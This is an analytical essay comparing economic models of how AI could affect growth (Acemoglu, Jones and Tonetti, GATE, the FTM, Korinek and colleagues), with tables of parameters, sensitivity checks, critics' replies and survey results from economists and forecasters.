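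Almost everyone also expects ordinary growth next year. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 50% chance of happening eventually. If believers put the chance of ordinary growth in 2027 at 95% and skeptics put it at 99%, an ordinary 2027 should only lower that person's confidence in the believers' view from 50% to 49%. Ten ordinary years in a row would lower it to about 40%, or further if the believers expected the chance of explosive growth to rise each year.

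Events so far have been an equally weak test of the FTM's dates. Only a few percent of the runs in the main analysis reach full automation by the end of 2026, so its absence to date rules out very few of them.

This reasoning becomes an excuse if no evidence could count against the model. A defender can blame missed predictions on slow adoption one year, bad statistics the next and cautious investors the year after. Epoch AI openly says that *GATE* is most useful for the broad dynamics of automation and that its numbers are much less reliable. But the prediction that growth speeds up once AI automates enough work has no date or threshold, so a century of ordinary growth could not refute it.

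Modelers could specify in advance how their predictions depend on spending and compute, then enter the actual figures each year and predict everything else. An error in predicting investment then wouldn't hide an error in predicting automation. By default, GATE assumes that each order of magnitude of compute past the threshold lets AI do another 15% of all tasks. If compute went two orders of magnitude past the threshold and AI could do hardly any new kinds of work, that assumption would be wrong, and slow adoption by companies couldn't explain the failure. This test would require an independent measure of which tasks AI can do, which nobody has for the whole economy.

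### Fitting the past

Modelers can find some errors by fitting a model to data up to, say, 2015 and checking how well it predicts the next ten years. Matching the data used to set the parameters is much weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Epoch AI chose GATE's θ to reproduce current progress in chips and software, so the model's initial rate of progress matches by construction. Jones and Tonetti's fit to American history is a broader check, but no historical period includes AI that can do most human work.

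*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds, as did Droppo and Elibol's study of speech models, that the gain from algorithms depends strongly on the amount of compute. The FTM and GATE treat the two as separate multipliers. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for a small training run of 10^16 FLOP the gain could be only about 20-fold. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Compute rose steadily over the period, so a model that assumes constant algorithmic progress could fit the data well even if much of that progress came from scaling up.

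The two accounts differ on what would happen if growth in training compute slowed. In the FTM and GATE, software progress would continue as long as research did. If most gains instead depend on scale, software progress would slow too. In Epoch AI's article, Ho cautions that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and that the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. He also points out that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

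The FTM's program already rejects draws that conflict with what AI could do when Davidson built the model. Someone could now also reject draws that conflict with the growth of chips, software and output since 2023, and see which predicted dates remain. If very few draws remained, the equations would probably be wrong.

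## Why rival models give such different answers

Economists using very similar equations have forecast both a barely measurable effect from AI and a singularity within six years. Charles Jones co-wrote the weak-links paper, in which growth stays below 3% for decades if past patterns continue, and Anton Korinek co-wrote the singularity paper. In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which uses the same equations to produce American growth rates for 2030 of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%. The differences come entirely from the inputs.

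### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate. It relies on a standard result that when some tasks become slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by:

share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut labor costs on these tasks by 27%, or total costs by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

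Acemoglu's estimate is low because he assumes that AI will do little work within ten years and will cut the cost of that work only modestly. His calculation leaves out the elasticity of substitution, which has almost no effect when changes are small, so his estimate is low for a different reason from Jones and Tonetti's.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept the method but disputed the inputs in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They estimated about 0.7 points a year, in a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Moderate changes to three numbers are enough to produce a tenfold difference. The method gives 0.7 points if AI can affect 44% of tasks, companies find it profitable for 51% of those, and it cuts total costs by 32%.

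Korinek and colleagues use the same multiplication to explain their middle scenario. In that scenario, AI can affect 30% of the work people do by 2030, people use it for 40% of that work, and each use cuts costs by 36%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labor receives 60% of income, so productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. Their full model gives 2.9%, so the multiplication approximates the full model well even for a gain several times Acemoglu's.

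### Measuring 70 years of automation

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on history instead of on estimates of what current AI can do. Their main equation splits productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate it at 3.6 percentage points a year for American business since 1950. This advantage, multiplied by capital's 35% share of income, accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% annual growth in productivity.

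The estimate depends on how quickly businesses automated, which nobody recorded. ChatGPT's answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These figures cover every kind of machine, including tractors and spreadsheets, so the 81% isn't comparable with the 10% of tasks that AI does at the start of GATE.

| Assumption | Machine advantage (points a year) | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
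| --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (default) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | Not reported |

The last row is the most worrying. Automation would have been half as fast if machines had done about 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. ChatGPT's estimates could easily be wrong by that much, especially for the 1950s. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries to see how much the answers vary, which will reveal random errors but not a bias shared by all the answers.

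The machine advantages in the table are lower bounds, so the true advantage could be well above 0.1 even if automation was half as fast. Jones and Tonetti derive these bounds by assuming that businesses tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as inverting a matrix, are often easy for machines.

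### Two simulated futures

In the simulation, new ideas make machines better at every task and people slightly better at theirs. Businesses switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. A fixed share of output funds research, which produces the ideas.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. If AI continues past patterns, machines initially improve by about 4% a year. If AI breaks with the past, machines improve by about 10% a year, which reflects the machine advantage in the computer industry. People improve by 0.5% a year in both cases, a rate Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

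The simulations also differ in what happens to the last tasks. In one version, people always do 3% of them. In another, the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In a third, labelled −3%, machines become cheaper than people at every task by some finite date. Historical data can't show which is right, because all three fit the past equally well.

Jones presented updated results in May 2026. The dates below are read from the graphs. (The introduction to the March version gives 2075 as the year when growth reaches 2.5%, but its graphs put it near 2060.)

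| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Past patterns continue** | | |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Growth in 2060 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Growth in 2080 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Extra income per person in 2060 | 13% | 15% |
| **Computer industry's pace everywhere** | | |
| Growth in 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The extra income is relative to a future in which growth never speeds up. In February, Jones and Tonetti put it at 19% for 2060. At the time, they estimated a machine advantage of 5 points, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave. The slow forecast has therefore changed little, even though the estimated machine advantage, an important input, has since fallen by more than a quarter.

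If past patterns continue, the three assumptions about the last tasks give almost identical growth for 75 years. At the computer industry's pace, the assumptions matter much sooner. In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks, in which case growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, which didn't happen. Its date for infinite income is better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving at the faster pace. If the faster pace started in 2026, the date would be about 2066.

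In this scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines improve by 10% a year and take seven years to double in productivity, whereas Moore's law usually means a doubling every two years. The simulation also leaves out much of the productivity growth in the computer industry, which was 12.8% a year. Up to 9 points of that came from improvements other than the machine advantage. The fast case is therefore not an upper limit on what AI could do, although Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes.

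### The models in common units

Jones and Tonetti's research equation has the same form as GATE's, with λ at 1 and φ at 3. Each doubling of research spending therefore produces a third of a doubling of ideas. A doubling of ideas produces 4.13 doublings of machine productivity in the slow case and 9.96 in the fast one. Dividing these by 3 gives research returns of about 1.4 and 3.3.

| Model | σ between tasks | Research return | Starting speed | All tasks automated? | Delay in adoption | Result |
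| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Almost no effect | No research | 4.6% of tasks in ten years | No | Included in the 4.6% | Under 0.1 points a year for ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | 0.3 | 1.4 | Machines improve 4% a year | Three versions | Included in the historical pace | 2.5% growth around 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | 0.3 | 3.3 | Machines improve 10% a year | Three versions | Included in the historical pace | About 10% growth in 2040 |
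| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | 0.35, with no effect on automation | AI does 30% of human work by 2030 | Cognitive tasks only | Separate input | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
| GATE | 0.61 | 5.2 for hardware, 1.25 for software | Effective compute grows about tenfold a year at recent rates | Yes | None | 23% growth in 2027 |
| FTM | 0.67 | About 5 for hardware | Effective compute grows fivefold a year | Cognitive tasks only | None | Output doubles every 2.4 years shortly before full automation |

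GATE and the FTM cover the world, while the other models cover the United States. Jones and Tonetti's return to research is for machines of every kind, while the returns in GATE and the FTM are for chips and algorithms.

### Do research returns explain the gap?

GATE's two returns add up to 6.45, almost five times Jones and Tonetti's slow value, so research returns are an obvious suspect.

Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of their feedback loop in one number:

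Φ = 0.17 + 0.57 × research return

The 0.17 is the return for human productivity, and the 0.57 is capital's share of income divided by labor's. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow case, so growth eventually levels off at 19% a year, and 2.06 in the fast one. (The 0.57 assumes a capital share of about 36%, but the parameters printed in the paper imply 41%. That would raise the slow Φ to 1.13, and growth would explode after about 165 years.)

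If capital's share of income is constant, their equations also give an approximate date for infinite income:

years = ln(1 + n/(a × g)) / n, where a = 1 − 1/Φ

Here *g* is initial growth in income per person and *n* is population growth, which is 1% a year. For the fast case, the formula gives 38 years, close to the 40 in the full simulation. Jones and Tonetti's own shortcut gives 23 years.

| Growth at the start | Return of 1.4 | Return of 3.3 | Return of 6.45 | Unlimited return |
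| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Never | 68 years | 52 years | 41 years |
| 4.2% | Never | 38 years | 28 years | 21 years |
| 20% | Never | 9 years | 7 years | 5 years |

The research return determines whether growth explodes, but it can't explain why some models produce an explosion within a decade. In this model, an economy that starts at 2% growth takes 41 years to reach one, even with an unlimited return. Research spending is a share of output, so it can't grow rapidly until output does. The model by Davidson and colleagues avoids this delay because its research fields feed directly into one another.

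### Changing one assumption at a time

The models differ far more in how quickly machines improve. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over about half of the remaining human tasks each time their productivity relative to cost rises tenfold compared with people's. That is generous compared with GATE, where a tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of all tasks. But at Jones and Tonetti's slow speed, a tenfold improvement takes about 40 years, even counting the rise in wages, while effective compute has recently grown tenfold in about a year.

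The table shows annual growth from automation alone at each model's pace and elasticity, assuming that AI is abundant for the tasks it has taken over, displaced workers move to other tasks, and capital keeps up.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | σ = 0.61 (GATE) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 21% (GATE, when AI can do 30% of tasks) | 41% | 84% |

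The pace of automation matters most. Giving the slow model GATE's elasticity less than doubles its growth, while giving it GATE's pace of automation multiplies its growth by 16. The 84% growth in the bottom row isn't a forecast, because nobody could build capital fast enough to reach it.

The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues point the same way. Their model also has a formula for output, so it is possible to start from the modest scenario and change one group of inputs at a time to its extreme value. With full employment, output in 2030 exceeds its level without AI by:

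| Inputs changed from the modest scenario | Extra output in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% |
| AI makes each task it does 2.2 times as productive, instead of 1.35 times | 2.7% |
| AI replaces workers in 90% of its uses, instead of 50%, and creates no new human tasks | 3.5% |
| AI does 30% of human work, instead of 4% | 13% |
| All of these | 43% |

Unemployment among displaced workers lowers the final figure to 32%. Research contributes very little, adding only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. The model can therefore produce 15% growth without a research explosion if it starts from the assumption that AI will do 30% of all human work within a few years. The paper acknowledges that its inputs may already include the results of AI improving itself.

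The pace of automation accounts for most of the gap in both comparisons, but the fast and slow models measure it differently. Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% refers to tasks that businesses have handed over to machines, while GATE's 21% refers to tasks that AI becomes able to do. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and businesses adopting it.

The rest of the disagreement is about how much effective compute adds to the economy. Computers improved enormously between 1950 and 2023, but Jones and Tonetti find that machines as a whole improved by only about 4% a year. Their slow case is reasonable if a tenfold increase in effective compute adds as little to the economy as past tenfold increases in computing did. GATE assumes that a tenfold increase in effective compute will automate far more, because AI can learn many kinds of work. Economic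 data from before 2023 can't show which view is right, and the models mostly rely on assumptions about it.

### Replies from people who expect faster growth

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) praises Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and an economist could have built it ten years earlier.

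Coey's most important objection is that the model has only one kind of idea, so progress in AI can speed up AI research only by first raising output. This causes the 41-year wait in the table above. A model with a separate stock of AI ideas could accelerate much sooner.

Coey also expects companies to aim their research at whatever is holding back production, because that is most profitable. In the model, by contrast, an idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. This is a fair criticism, but companies had the same incentive over the past 70 years, so the historical pace of automation already reflects it. For the criticism to change the model's results, AI would have to make research easier to direct, not only more profitable.

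Machines might also help people do the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. A nurse with a good AI assistant may be able to care for more patients, but in the model, better machines don't directly help people with tasks that still need a person. This could matter a lot if some tasks are never automated, because long-run growth then depends on how quickly people improve. If they improved by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, growth would never fall below roughly its current rate.

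Two other suggestions would probably change less. Coey proposes adding digital workers that people can accumulate, but capital in the model already accumulates and does automated tasks. Digital workers would help only if they could do tasks that other machines can't. Coey also thinks AI may change the exponents in the research equation, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work, but a higher return alone still leaves a wait of several decades. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

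Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. McCluskey thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. After that, no task needed for growth would require a person, so the elasticity would no longer limit growth through a shortage of human labor. Other bottlenecks, such as energy, would limit it instead.

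McCluskey's reasoning holds if the robots arrive, but the evidence for when they will arrive is weaker. It comes mostly from AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive tasks, which McCluskey expects to carry over to physical ones. The forecast also requires factories to expand robot production much faster than 30% a year, because at that rate the world would not have one industrial robot for every ten workers until the 2040s.

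### What economists and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the accompanying working paper of the same title, the median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

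Economists and AI experts also gave similar probabilities of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, at 61% and 62% respectively. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that economists expect slow growth because they expect less AI progress than the experts do.

The median answers from the 10,980 American adults whom Korinek and colleagues surveyed in August 2026 imply faster growth, close to the scenario with 5.4% growth in 2030. The adults answered questions about what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it, and the model was used to calculate growth from their answers. Their views varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time on a task suited to it and 49% expecting it to cut the time by at least half.

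Economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, a scenario in which AI by 2030 can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. Their low forecasts therefore can't come only from doubts about what AI will be able to do.

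The respondents' written reasons resemble the objections to GATE and the FTM. The Forecasting Research Institute lists slow adoption, tasks that still need people, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich economy. Some economists also thought that an aging population, trade wars or harm from AI itself would cancel part of the gain.

The 3.5% forecast looks cautious under Jones and Tonetti's formula. If growth averaged 3.5% instead of 2% from 2026 to 2050, output would be about 42% higher. With σ at 0.3 and displaced workers moving to other jobs, unlimited AI would produce that gain by taking over only about a fifth of the work people do now. The economists forecast 3.5% for a world where machines can do nearly all of that work, so they must be expecting very slow adoption, severe shortages or serious damage from other causes.
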